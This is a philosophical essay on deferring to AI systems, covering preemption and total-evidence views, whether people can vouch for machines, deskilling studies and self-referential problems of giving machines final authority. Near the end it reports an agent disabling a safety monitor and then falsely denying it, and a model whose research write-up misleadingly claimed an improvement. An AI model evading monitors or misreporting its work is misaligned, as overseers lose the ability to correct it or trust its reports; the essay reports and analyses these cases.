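The objection shares a weakness that Jäger identifies in Lackey's version. It works if an authority is anyone whom people *believe* to be superior, but the definition that Lange uses requires the superiority to be real. Under that definition, neither a white supremacist leader nor a badly biased AI system is an authority, so preemptionism does not require anyone to defer to them. People still have to recognise which authorities are real, but this is also hard on the total evidence view, because someone whose other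 evidence all comes from the same corrupt source gains little by weighing it carefully.

Lackey raises a related problem in *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*. A doctor who is sexually assaulting a patient may tell her that the procedure is standard, and preemption seems to require her to believe him. Hexsel replies that the patient can see he would say this whether or not it was true. She needs no medical knowledge to see that, so preemption doesn't rule out her reasoning. A user can discount a machine's report that it is working properly for the same reason, if a faulty machine would produce the same report.

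### Losing one's own grounds

The remaining objection applies even when the person and the machine agree. Suppose the doctor has already diagnosed pneumonia from the patient's fever and the sounds in their chest, and the system then reports pneumonia too. Preemption tells the doctor to hold the belief only because the system reported it. Jäger and another philosopher, Katherine Dormandy, see this as a step backwards, since the doctor's original reasons were good. Dormandy argues that an authority's verdict and a separate reason can support a belief better than the verdict alone:

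P(pneumonia | verdict and fever) > P(pneumonia | verdict).

She assumes that the two reasons are consistent and that neither implies the other or makes it less likely. Keeping both also protects the doctor if the hospital later finds a fault in the system.

Preemptionists suspect that weighing your own evidence alongside the system's verdict counts some of that evidence twice. If the system already used the patient's temperature, for example, the fever may have contributed to its verdict. Grundmann adds that even when a layperson and an expert agree, the expert's judgement is safer to rely on, because the layperson may have reached the right answer by luck.

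He doesn't think people have to forget their own reasons, though. They can accept the verdict first and then try to understand why it is right. Someone whose own reasoning regularly leads to the expert's answers has become an expert and can rely on that reasoning. In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), Jäger prefers what he calls a Socratic authority, who helps people see how good their own reasons are. A good teacher wants pupils to see where they went wrong, which they can't do if they have set their reasoning aside.

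Keren argues that trust involves giving up one's own evidence, because continuing to rely on it would be a precaution, like installing cameras to watch a babysitter. Jäger replies that this does not show when trust is rational. He adds that trust comes in degrees, so people can take fewer precautions without giving them all up.

Lange thinks the loss is worse with an opaque machine. A doctor can often reconstruct roughly why a colleague reached a diagnosis, but may have no idea which features of an X-ray led to the system's verdict. The doctor then gives up one set of grounds without getting another. This is also a problem for Grundmann's advice to defer first and understand later, because the understanding may never come.

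### Lange's rule

Lange turns the total evidence view into a rule. People should defer to an AI authority by default, but withhold or reconsider their deference if any of these conditions holds:

- **Domain mismatch.** The question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system.
- **Signs of unreliability.** There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- **Conflicting authority.** A human or AI authority of comparable reliability disagrees.
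- **New evidence.** The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Suppose the X-ray system reports pneumonia in a patient whose X-ray looks clear to the doctor. If the patient is six years old and the hospital tested the system only on adults, that is a domain mismatch. If the hospital's records show that the system often mistakes surgical scars for infection, and this patient has had lung surgery, that is a sign of unreliability. A radiologist who is about as accurate as the system and thinks the X-ray is clear would be a conflicting authority, but an inexperienced doctor would not. The blood test would be new evidence.

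If none of these conditions holds, the doctor should accept that the patient has pneumonia, even though the X-ray looks clear. If the blood test suggests otherwise, Lange allows the doctor either to give the result to the system and ask for another assessment or to weigh it against the original verdict. The rule then requires the doctor to stop taking the verdict for granted, but not to conclude that the patient is healthy.

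### How far the rule differs from preemption

In practice this looks a lot like preemption with exceptions. Grundmann also lets people use reasons an expert has not considered, reject claims outside the expert's area, and take disagreement among experts into account. Anyone with enough evidence that a system is unreliable could stop treating it as an expert. One difference is that a single comparable authority is enough to trigger Lange's rule, while Grundmann's usual example is a majority of experts against one.

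*The Weaknesses of Weak Preemptionism* argues that some qualified versions of preemption cannot explain how a layperson could rationally go on disagreeing with an authority. Lange's rule may face a similar difficulty when none of its triggers applies. The doctor who thinks the X-ray looks clear has no new evidence, only a different reading of the same image, so under the rule the doctor should defer. But the admissions example showed that a second reading can be a useful warning even when it should not decide the outcome. A view that counted all the evidence would let the doctor's reading slightly lower their confidence in the machine's verdict.

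The trigger for new evidence has the opposite problem, because Lange sets no minimum strength for that evidence. A parole board member who interviews a prisoner almost always learns something that was not in the scoring tool's data. If any new evidence is enough, the board will reconsider nearly every verdict, and deference will hardly be the default. If only strong evidence counts, someone has to say how strong, and the rule then comes close to the high threshold for overrides that Grove and Meehl recommended.

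The triggers are also useful only to people who can detect them. One doctor may see too few patients to notice a recurring error, and two AI systems may agree because their developers trained them on the same flawed data. Lange therefore says an AI authority should have a record of sustained accuracy, regular checks on its reliability, and a way for users to tell when a trigger applies. He admits that few current systems will easily meet these requirements, though some narrow medical imaging systems come close. So the rule's default covers far fewer machines than people already use.

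Lange sees the triggers as a reason to keep people in control, independent of moral ideas such as accountability. A doctor who learns that the system is probably wrong about a patient cannot act on this if the hospital forbids overrides. The hospital can look for recurring errors and domain mismatches before the patient arrives, but it may need someone who knows the case to recognise new evidence. This supports giving that person an override only if they can tell new evidence from a hunch. Otherwise the rule would let them justify the same bad overrides that the formula's defenders wanted to prevent.

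## Whether people who judge badly can know that a machine judges better

On either view of deference, someone, normally a person, has to establish that a machine is reliable before anyone relies on it. The first form of the self-undermining objection is that if people judge so badly that a machine should replace them, it isn't obvious why anyone should believe them when they say the machine judges better.

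### The argument from dependence on human judgement

The charge has three premises:

1. People produced the evidence that the machine judges better. They chose the goal, labelled the data, designed the test and read the result.
2. If their judgement is too poor to decide the cases, it is too poor to vouch for the machine.
3. If their judgement is good enough to vouch for the machine, the case for removing it from the decisions weakens.

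People have to assess the evidence that a machine judges better. Defenders who say that people judge too badly to decide must therefore either give up that evidence or admit that human judgement is better than they claimed.

The first premise is largely right. Stader (2024), in *Algorithms Don’t Have A Future*, finds human judgement in all three of the usual ways to train a neural network, a program that adjusts itself to data. In supervised learning, the network learns from examples that people have labelled. In reinforcement learning, it repeats whatever earns a reward, and people decide what to reward. Unsupervised learning needs neither labels nor rewards, but people still choose what to record and interpret the patterns, as when an insurer finds that an occupation is associated with a disease.

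Support for the second premise comes from a debate about human experts. Philosophers have proposed signs that help a layperson choose between experts who disagree, such as a good track record, freedom from bias and the agreement of other experts. Levy (2024) replies in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that using these signs well takes expertise. For example, agreement among scientists is weak evidence if they have merely copied one another. But all scientists rely on colleagues to some extent, and only someone who knows the field can tell how much reliance is too much. Levy concludes that the signs help people extend the trust they already have to new sources, but cannot help someone who has no idea whom to trust.

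In a footnote, though, Levy grants that choosing between two answers arguably takes less expertise than finding one from scratch. The main reply to the charge relies on the same kind of difference.

### Scoring a record is easier than deciding a case

People can check whether a prediction was right even if they couldn't have made it themselves. A parole board may be bad at predicting who will reoffend, but two years later anyone can look up who was convicted.

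The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, says that track records may be a layperson's best evidence about whom to trust. But he finds this puzzling, because laypeople have no opinions of their own about the subject, or no confidence in them, so it is unclear how they could tell whether an expert's past answers were right. They can at least check an expert's predictions by waiting to see what happens.

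Suppose a machine and a parole board each predict whether 1,000 released prisoners will be convicted again within two years. When the two years are up, a clerk checks the court records and finds that the machine was right about 700 prisoners and the board about 620. The machine might just have been lucky. The standard error measures how far a result like this typically strays by chance, and for the gap between the two scores it is

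√(0.70 × 0.30 / 1,000 + 0.62 × 0.38 / 1,000) ≈ 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points.

The actual gap is 8 points, or nearly four standard errors. If the machine and the board were equally good, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 5,000 tests. This assumes their mistakes are unrelated. If they tend to go wrong on the same prisoners, chance is an even less likely explanation.

The clerk doesn't need to be good at predicting crime, so the second premise is false here. The third is also false, because being able to read court records isn't a reason to put the clerk on the parole board.

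The reply depends on outcomes that are independent of the judgement being tested. Court records only partly qualify, because they show whom the police caught and the courts convicted. If the police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others, a machine can score well by predicting where the police will look.

### When a judge supplies the answers

Often nobody knows the outcomes, and the people who test a machine compare its answers with an expert's labels instead. Suppose the clerk has no court records, only the opinion of a retired judge who is right about 62% of prisoners, and whose mistakes have nothing to do with the machine's or the board's. The machine agrees with the judge when both are right or both are wrong:

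0.70 × 0.62 + 0.30 × 0.38 = 54.8%.

For the board, the figure is

0.62 × 0.62 + 0.38 × 0.38 = 52.9%.

The gap has shrunk from 8 points to 1.9, which is less than one standard error. In roughly one test in five, the board would come out ahead. The scores look stranger still with two more systems in the test:

| System tested | Right about the outcome | Agrees with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| One that is always right | 100% | 62% |
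| The machine | 70% | 54.8% |
| The parole board | 62% | 52.9% |
| One that copies the judge | 62% | 100% |

A system that copies every one of the judge's mistakes gets a perfect score, while a system that makes no mistakes gets 62%.

More cases would help with only one of these problems. As long as the judge's mistakes are independent, a test about 19 times as large would show the machine's lead over the board as clearly as the court records did. But the copying system would score 100% in a test of any size. This is a practical worry because supervised learning trains a system to reproduce labels. If the same judge labels both the training cases and the test cases, a high score may show only that the system has learned to label cases as the judge does.

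Adding judges helps if they make different mistakes. A majority vote of three independent judges, each right 62% of the time, would be right about 68% of the time. But Goldman shows mathematically that a guru's blind follower adds nothing to the evidence, even though the follower is as reliable as the guru. The same is true of someone who follows the guru only 80% or 40% of the time, if they are as likely to follow when the guru is wrong as when the guru is right. If three judges learned the same bad rule of thumb, their combined judgment may be little better than that of one.

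The reply works well where outcomes don't depend on the judges, and less well where the labels are poor but independent. It fails where the machine shares the mistakes of the people who mark it. Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* calls a subject a *cognitive island* if only experts can evaluate other experts in it. A subject is an island if outsiders have no test of expertise in it and it has no link to another subject that has one. Reading X-rays is not an island, because a surgeon can sometimes operate and see whether the tumour is there. Questions that never produce an outcome to score may well be islands.

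### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, people can check a machine's answers without outcomes or expert labels. By 2026, AI systems had solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, and many of the systems' proofs were in a form that a computer can check.

Checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to make 8,051, but anyone with a pencil can confirm that 83 × 97 does. Similarly, a proof checker such as Lean goes through a proof step by step and accepts each step only if fixed logical rules allow it. The core of the checker is a fairly small program that could never have found the proof itself, so a weak checker can confirm the work of a much stronger reasoner.

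People still have to make sure the computer has checked the right claim. Suppose someone wants a proof that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but mistakenly defines "prime" so that every whole number counts. The claim is now trivial, since any such number is 1 plus another whole number, and the checker will rightly accept a one-line proof. Spotting such a mistake takes some mathematical judgement, though usually much less than following a long proof.

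This is a clear counterexample to the second premise, but it does little to support giving machines final authority. Someone who accepts a checked proof is not deferring to the system that found it, and could accept the same proof from a known liar. Most of the disputed decisions also can't be checked this way, since nobody can prove that a prisoner will reoffend.

### Zagzebski on trusting oneself first

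The objection can extend even to simple counting. A clerk counting convictions relies on eyesight, memory and arithmetic, so if human judgement in general is suspect, so is the count.

Linda Zagzebski's work on authority contains an answer. People cannot check whether their memory and senses are reliable without using them. In *Trust in Others and Self-Trust*, Zagzebski (2017) argues that people therefore have to trust themselves before they can have reasons for anything, because otherwise they have no reason to think their reasons point to the truth. They can still discover mistakes, because these clash with other things they believe or perceive. For example, someone who remembers turning off the sprinklers gives up that memory on hearing them come on.

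Zagzebski then argues that self-trust leads to trust in others. Other people have faculties like mine, so if I trust my own, to be consistent I must also generally trust theirs. I will also judge some of those people more likely than I am to reach the truth, which is her condition for being an authority. According to the philosopher Anne Baril's review of Zagzebski's 2012 book, Zagzebski counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities.

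On this account, people can coherently use imperfect judgement to find something better, just as people with poor eyesight choose their glasses by looking through them. Zagzebski also limits preemption to the question that the authority answers, so people can still use their own reasons for other purposes. For example, a doctor who defers to a machine about pneumonia can still judge for herself whether the machine is any good.

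Baril doubts Zagzebski's step from self-trust to trust in others. Zagzebski says it is rational to trust ourselves because anything else would create inner conflict. Baril compares this to trusting yourself because someone will give you a cupcake if you do. The cupcake gives you no reason to trust another person, however similar their faculties are to yours. Elizabeth Fricker's *Doing (Better) What Comes Naturally* (2015) makes a related objection, that believing rationally and removing inner conflict are different and sometimes work against each other.

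For machines, this step matters less, because an X-ray classifier's faculties are not much like a doctor's. The case for trusting it has to rest on the careful judgement that it does better, which requires evidence such as a track record. Zagzebski's argument defends people's right to use such evidence but doesn't supply any. It also gives little protection against mistakes that a person and a machine share. The retired judge could reflect for years on a system that copies his labels and find nothing that clashed with his own views. Zagzebski accepts that prejudiced people often fail to notice their prejudices even when they reflect as carefully as they can, and she recommends listening to people outside one's own community.

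### Stader on what calculation needs from judgement

Stader objects to the idea that machines ever take over from human judgement. He argues that calculation has no meaning or purpose until people give it one. For example, someone could describe every step of the program that runs a traffic light and still not know what a traffic light is.

Stader argues that anyone who uses a machine's output also accepts earlier judgements, made by the people who chose the data and assumptions behind it. He calls these judgements *prejudices*, in an old philosophical sense that need not imply bigotry. People can use the output thoughtfully if they know what the prejudices were, so he wants AI systems to be transparent about them. *Algorithms Don't Have A Past* (Lindia 2024), a commentary on Stader's paper, separates the programmer's prejudices from those in the dataset and suggests that full transparency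 may be impossible.

If Stader is right, "the machine judges better" is never a purely mathematical finding. The clerk found that the machine is better at predicting convictions within two years. A human has to judge whether better predictions make for better parole decisions, and Tony Marabella, the former Louisiana judge, might well say they don't.

But this does not mean that people should be able to overrule the machine in particular cases. A traffic light means something only because people gave it a meaning, but drivers still shouldn't ignore it whenever they think they know better. Stader's argument better supports leaving people to choose the goal and the machine, which is compatible with giving the machine the final say in each case.

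### Why the vouching has to continue

Even good evidence for a machine goes out of date, because the law changes, different people go to prison, and the developer releases new versions. Someone then has to test the machine again, which leads to a second form of the charge. If people lose their skills by relying on the machine, they may be able to vouch for it at first but not later. Following the view would then destroy its support, as with the patient who stopped taking the tablets.

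Checking a machine does not always require skill at deciding cases. A clerk can count convictions just as well even if nobody has sat on a parole board for ten years. But some tests depend on expert labels, which usually come from the same doctors or judges who now rely on the machine.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

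In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The AI marked suspicious spots on the screen, and it came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The team compared examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with examinations on AI-free days in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the AI arrived, to allow for the doctors getting used to it. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

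The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before the AI arrived, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards on days without AI, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The rate fell at all four centres, and the link with AI remained after the team adjusted for the patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. If so, the doctors may have been making less effort rather than losing an ability.

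The study cannot show that AI caused the drop. The later patients were slightly younger, which would tend to lower the rate, and more of them were men, which would tend to raise it. Poland also suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI. These patients may have differed in ways the team did not record. The team also had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

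On days with AI, the detection rate was 25.3%, also lower than the 28.4% before AI was introduced, although that difference could be due to chance. Either the doctors had got worse and the AI only partly made up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed, at 0.062 before and 0.063 after. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) says this is hard to reconcile with a loss of skill.

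### A Norwegian trial and later reviews

A Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill among doctors who used AI and then stopped. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. For the six experienced doctors, the figure was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. After adjusting for which doctors did the examinations, the team found no clear change between the two periods without AI.

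The trial could have missed a modest loss, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase. The Norwegian doctors had also stopped using AI by the time the team retested them, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may fade once doctors stop using AI. The Polish arrangement is more relevant to the objection that the view undermines itself, because people who repeatedly vouch for a machine will still be relying on it between assessments.

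Reviewers remain cautious about whether clinicians are losing skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, from October 2026, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study, and says that seasonal changes or a different mix of patients could explain that result. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, from September, calls the evidence from colonoscopy inconsistent.

### Experiments outside medicine

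Randomised experiments can show cause and effect more clearly, but so far they have mostly been short. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some people an AI assistant for a set of fraction problems, then removed it without warning for the last three. In the first experiment, they solved 57% of those three, compared with 74% for people who had never had the assistant. But the team had excluded anyone who did badly on the earlier problems, and the assistant could have helped weak participants avoid exclusion. A second experiment used a test beforehand to prevent this, and the gap was smaller, at 71% against 77%.

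In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the last problems, while people who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the group without AI. This might mean hints are harmless, but participants chose how to use the assistant, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) has a similar limitation. People who asked an AI for help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone, but they may have been worse at the puzzles to begin with.

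A session of about 15 minutes is weak evidence about a doctor with 27 years of experience. Other studies are closer to ordinary work. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 52 software engineers did a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The AI group did especially badly at diagnosing errors in code, a skill people need to check a machine's work. But the engineers had failed to learn something new, rather than lost a skill they already had. The article also reports a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system without AI for more than ten years. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

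Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, reviews evidence on checking whether claims are true, a skill close to the one vouching requires. In one four-week study, people judged new claims just after using AI, and their accuracy fell from week to week. The study had no group without AI, so something other than AI may explain the decline. Trattner also cites an experiment on a different task, in which AI helped people while they had it and the researchers detected no loss of skill afterwards.

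There is some evidence that relying on machines weakens people's skills, but nobody has shown that it leaves experienced people unable to tell whether a machine still works.

### Audits and unaided practice

Defenders can answer the continuing form of the charge with outcome audits. If a clerk checks the machine's verdicts against court records every year, it doesn't matter whether the parole board's own judgment has declined. An audit can be fairly small. If the machine is right 70% of the time and the board 62%, about 280 cases are enough for the expected gap between them to be two standard errors.

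But the audit needs current human decisions to compare with the machine's. If people stopped making parole decisions in 2026, an audit in 2036 could show that the machine was right 70% of the time, but not whether people would now do better or worse. Audits also work less well where the outcome is known only if experts find it. Norway's national colonoscopy registry made the trial there possible by recording what doctors found in each examination. Such a registry can show that a doctor finds fewer polyps than before, but it cannot count the polyps that everyone missed.

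The other reply is to schedule regular practice without the machine. Trattner cites research on pilots that supports this reasoning. The skills they rarely practised got worse, especially mental ones such as navigation. Unaided work would also give the auditors an up-to-date human record to compare with the machine's.

The Polish study gives some reason to doubt that working without AI prevents deskilling. Its doctors already worked without AI on some days, and their detection rate was lower on those days. If the drop was real, ordinary unaided work did not prevent it, at least over three months. Planned practice with feedback might do better. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, says in the Scientific American article that there is no established solution to deskilling yet. Trattner proposes trials in which one group practises without AI and everyone takes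 a test later, which could show whether practice helps.

If the machine really is better, unaided practice will mean worse decisions for some patients or prisoners. A parole board could avoid this by writing down its own prediction before it sees the machine's verdict, and then letting the verdict stand. The board would still get practice, and auditors could compare its predictions with the machine's. This is harder to arrange in colonoscopy, where the doctor has to find the adenoma while the camera is still inside the patient.

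## What happens when the rule is applied to itself

Even if people can judge a machine well enough to vouch for it, they also have to decide on a rule about who should decide. The broadest rule, "give every decision to whoever decides better", has three problems when "every decision" includes decisions about the rule and the machine.

### The decision to adopt the rule

Suppose a government has a machine that outperforms its officials at everything anyone has measured. The ministers must choose whether to adopt the broad rule and put the machine in charge. That choice is a decision too, so the rule covers it. If the ministers make the choice, at least one important decision stays with the worse decider. If the machine makes it, the ministers must already accept that its verdict should stand, which is what they were trying to decide.

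In *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), the philosopher David Lewis described a similar problem with choosing the most accurate *inductive method*, a systematic way of letting evidence determine how strongly to believe things. Estimating accuracy itself requires an inductive method, and different methods may give different answers about which is most accurate. Lewis compares this to consumer magazines that rank consumer magazines, where a reader needs to know which magazine to trust before using the rankings to choose one.

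The simplest reply is to limit the rule to a class of cases. Louisiana's law, for example, makes TIGER's refusals final in parole cases. Passing the law was not a parole case, so the legislators could decide to use TIGER without making an exception to their own rule.

The drawback is that people still choose the machine, the cases it covers and when to replace it. This is a problem for anyone who wanted machines in charge because people choose badly. People can also use this power to override the machine slowly. If a corrections secretary withdrew a tool every time it blocked the release of someone with influential friends, its verdicts would be final only in name. A law could prevent this by letting the secretary replace a tool only after an audit of several hundred cases. People would then be judging the tool's record, which they do better than judging prisoners.

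A defender who wants to avoid this drawback could instead propose a single exception. People would make one last decision, to hand over all later ones, including the choice of the next machine. This is coherent, just as a monarch can use royal power to abdicate. But evidence that a machine is fit to decide goes out of date, and after the handoff the machine itself would judge whether it was still fit, and nobody else could act on a bad audit. Bentham's Bulldog proposes a reversible handoff, which would avoid this problem, at least early on.

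### A machine that advises against its own authority

Suppose the ministers adopt the broad rule anyway. They ask the machine whether it should have the final say, and its answer is no. They must then either follow that answer and drop the rule, or keep the rule and overrule the machine in doing so.

The defender might say that the machine has made a mistake, as even a good decider sometimes does. But the case for giving the machine final authority depends on the premise that people cannot tell which of its verdicts are wrong. A defender who accepts that premise has no good reason to call this verdict a mistake.

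Lewis explains why advice of this kind is damaging. In his terms, a method *recommends* whichever method it estimates to be most accurate, and it is *immodest* if it recommends itself. Someone who trusts a method that isn't immodest has a reason to switch to the one it recommends, and to switch again if that one isn't immodest either. Lewis concludes that only an immodest method can keep a person's trust.

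Immodesty does not show that a method is any good, though. Lewis tests the idea on a family of methods studied by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, which predict by counting past cases and adding λ imaginary ones, spread evenly over the possible outcomes. Suppose the outcomes are reoffending and not reoffending, and the only prisoner released so far has reoffended. With λ = 2, the chance that the next one will reoffend is

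(1 + 1) / (1 + 2) = 2/3.

With λ = 0 there are no imaginary cases, and the chance is 1/1, or 100%.

Lewis proved that, under Carnap's measure of accuracy, exactly one method in the family is immodest on any given evidence. When all the cases so far are alike, that method is the one with λ = 0, so the only method that passes the test is certain about the next prisoner after seeing one. Lewis thought this plainly unreasonable, but he kept the test and preferred to reject the measure of accuracy. A later correction to how the methods estimate accuracy makes every method in the family immodest, so the test cannot help anyone choose between them.

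Elga (2010), in *How to Disagree about How to Disagree*, uses the magazines to show how advice can become impossible to follow. Suppose *Consumer Reports* tells readers to buy only toaster X, but also tells them that *Consumer Reports* is worthless and that they should follow *Smart Shopper*, which recommends only toaster Y. No reader can follow all of this advice.

A machine would be in the same position if it rated a prisoner as high risk, the parole board rated him as low risk, and the machine also reported that the board was the better judge. But a machine can advise people to keep an override without rating anyone's judgment above its own. A surgeon may be confident about an operation and still tell the patient to get a second opinion and make the final choice. Similarly, a machine could report that its estimate is the best available, but that people might catch a fault it cannot detect,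 or that the decision is theirs to make. This advice is coherent, though a government that had promised to obey the machine in everything would still have to drop that rule to follow it.

### The same charge in the debate about disagreement

Philosophers have had a version of this argument about disagreements between people. Under the *equal weight view*, if someone as able and well informed as you disagrees with you, you should give their conclusion the same weight as your own. Elga (2006) defended this view in *Reflection and Disagreement*.

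The view that we should give our equals' opinions the same weight as our own is itself a philosophical position. Weatherson points out that some of his equally talented and informed friends accept it while others don't. Suppose one philosopher is 90% confident in the view, and an equally good one is only 10% confident. If the first follows the view and gives both opinions equal weight, their confidence falls to 50%, and they no longer believe it.

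By 2010 Elga had concluded that this refutes any view that people should give ground in every disagreement. He thought one could still hold a partly conciliatory view, that people should give ground about many things but not about disagreement itself.

This may look like special pleading. Elga imagines a reader who complains that the editors of *Consumer Reports* are rigorous about toasters and cars but always put their own magazine first. He thinks the editors have a good answer. When they publish a recommendation, they present it as a good one, and they cannot consistently do that while claiming that contrary recommendations are better.

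The exemption may also be unnecessary. The toaster advice is impossible to follow because it recommends two different toasters. The philosopher who ends up at 50% does not face conflicting instructions, and has only lost the grounds for accepting the view. The view may still be right, as may the website's advice not to believe websites.

The government could copy Elga's exemption by letting the machine decide everything except whether it should decide. The rule would then be coherent, and Elga's answer to the picky reader shows that the exemption need not be arbitrary. But neither point supports the rule, because the editors of a worthless magazine would also have to rank their own magazine first.

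A better reason for the exemption is that the machine's record does not cover the question. An auditor can count how often the machine was right about pneumonia or reoffending, but no records show who ought to have the final say. This reason applies equally when the machine's answer is yes, so a defender who uses it cannot cite that answer as support either. Like the limited rule, it leaves people to decide how much authority the machine should have.

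The total evidence view faces a milder form of the problem. If a reliable system concluded that people should give AI verdicts no weight, supporters of the view would have to count that conclusion as a reason against it. But they could weigh it alongside their other reasons, and might become less confident without giving up the view. Preemptionists who recognised the system as an authority on the subject would have to set their other reasons aside.

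### Models trained to accept oversight

Developers now state in writing that they want their models to leave people in control. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models should use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, while "remaining faithful to human intent and oversight".

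A new section of OpenAI's Model Spec covers oversight directly. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, reports that the model should remain correctable, make errors and risks visible, and not get around monitoring, correction or shutdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that it should also flag disagreements with people's decisions, and sums up OpenAI's position as letting people go ahead with a foolish choice after a warning. Mowshowitz also quotes OpenAI's concern about a model that undermines human agency "by substituting its own judgment".

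In September, Microsoft published a draft with a similar aim, the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the draft is 37 pages long and that Microsoft wants people to keep meaningful control over superintelligence. Microsoft intends the code to guide models from 2027, so it does not explain how today's models answer.

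If a model trained on such a document advises people to keep the last word, it is tempting to treat this as an expert admission. But the model would probably give the same answer whether or not it was true. Suppose the ministers start out thinking there is a 50% chance that people should keep the last word. The model advises this 99% of the time if it is the right answer and 97% of the time if it is the wrong one. When they hear the advice, the odds become

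1/1 × 99/97 ≈ 1.02, or a 50.5% chance.

The ministers have learned little from the advice beyond what the developer wanted. The developer's reasons may be good, but the ministers can read and assess those for themselves, as they could any argument the model offered.

If a model trained to accept oversight asked for final authority instead, that would be more surprising but hard to interpret. The model might have found a reason strong enough to outweigh its training. Or the training might have failed, in which case people would have less reason to trust the model with power.

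Training does not guarantee the intended behaviour. In *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. A week before the update, OpenAI disclosed that an agent it had built disabled a monitor meant to keep it safe, and afterwards gave a false denial. An agent's behaviour around a monitor is better evidence of whether the agent can be trusted than what it says about oversight.

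Defenders of a broad handoff can therefore dismiss a trained model's modesty about its own authority as merely a product of its training, but its answers about what is valuable may then be products of training too. Bentham's Bulldog proposes asking sufficiently able AI systems what is valuable, so the proposal needs some way to distinguish what a system has worked out from what its developer taught it to say.

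### A gauge that proves itself accurate

The third problem arises when the evidence that a machine is reliable comes from the machine itself. Lewis retells a story about a fortune teller who is asked whether her crystal gazing works. She looks into the crystal ball, sees the answer "Yes", and reports that she has investigated the matter.

The philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a less obvious case in 2000. Roxanne's fuel gauge is accurate, but she has no reason to think so. Barnett adds that she cannot see into the tank or remember whether she filled it recently. One morning she sees that the gauge reads "full" and concludes that the tank is full. Putting the two together, she concludes that the gauge was right this time. She does this every morning for a month, counts 30 successes and no failures, and decides that the gauge is reliable.

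Philosophers call this *bootstrapping*. She could have got the same result from a gauge that was stuck on "full", so 30 out of 30 is no evidence that hers works. She needed an independent check, and *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* suggests a dipstick. Suppose the tank is really full on a quarter of mornings, at random. A gauge stuck on "full" would then match the dipstick ten times in a row with a probability of

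(1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million.

Roxanne's mistake is easy to see but hard to rule out. Stewart Cohen, another philosopher, called this the problem of easy knowledge. If people can learn from a source before they know that it is reliable, nothing seems to stop Roxanne from learning that the tank is full and reasoning from there. If they must first know that the source is reliable, they need a second source to establish that, and they must first know that the second source is reliable too. This is the ancient problem of the criterion, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains.

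Barnett thinks Roxanne's mistake comes before the circular step, when she relies on the gauge to tell her about the fuel. In his view, nobody may appeal to a questionable source on any matter, including its own reliability. Similarly, people with no independent reason to trust an AI system cannot rely on its verdict that its successor is safe or that an audit treated it fairly.

A machine's own output can still expose a fault. If a car's fuel gauge shows more fuel after a long drive without refueling, something is wrong with the gauge. If a system gives two contradictory answers about the same X-ray, at least one of them is wrong. Passing these tests shows only that a machine is consistent, and a consistent machine can still be wrong, as a stuck gauge can.

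### What two models reported about their own research

An experiment by the research group Epoch AI shows how misleading a machine's account of its own success can be. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had to invent a new way of training AI systems. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and no internet access. The team compared their results with those of a recent human-invented method that neither model had seen.

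Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after the team adjusted for its slower training and excluded improvements due to chance. Fable 5 did not improve performance, but its write-up included a misleading claim of improvement.

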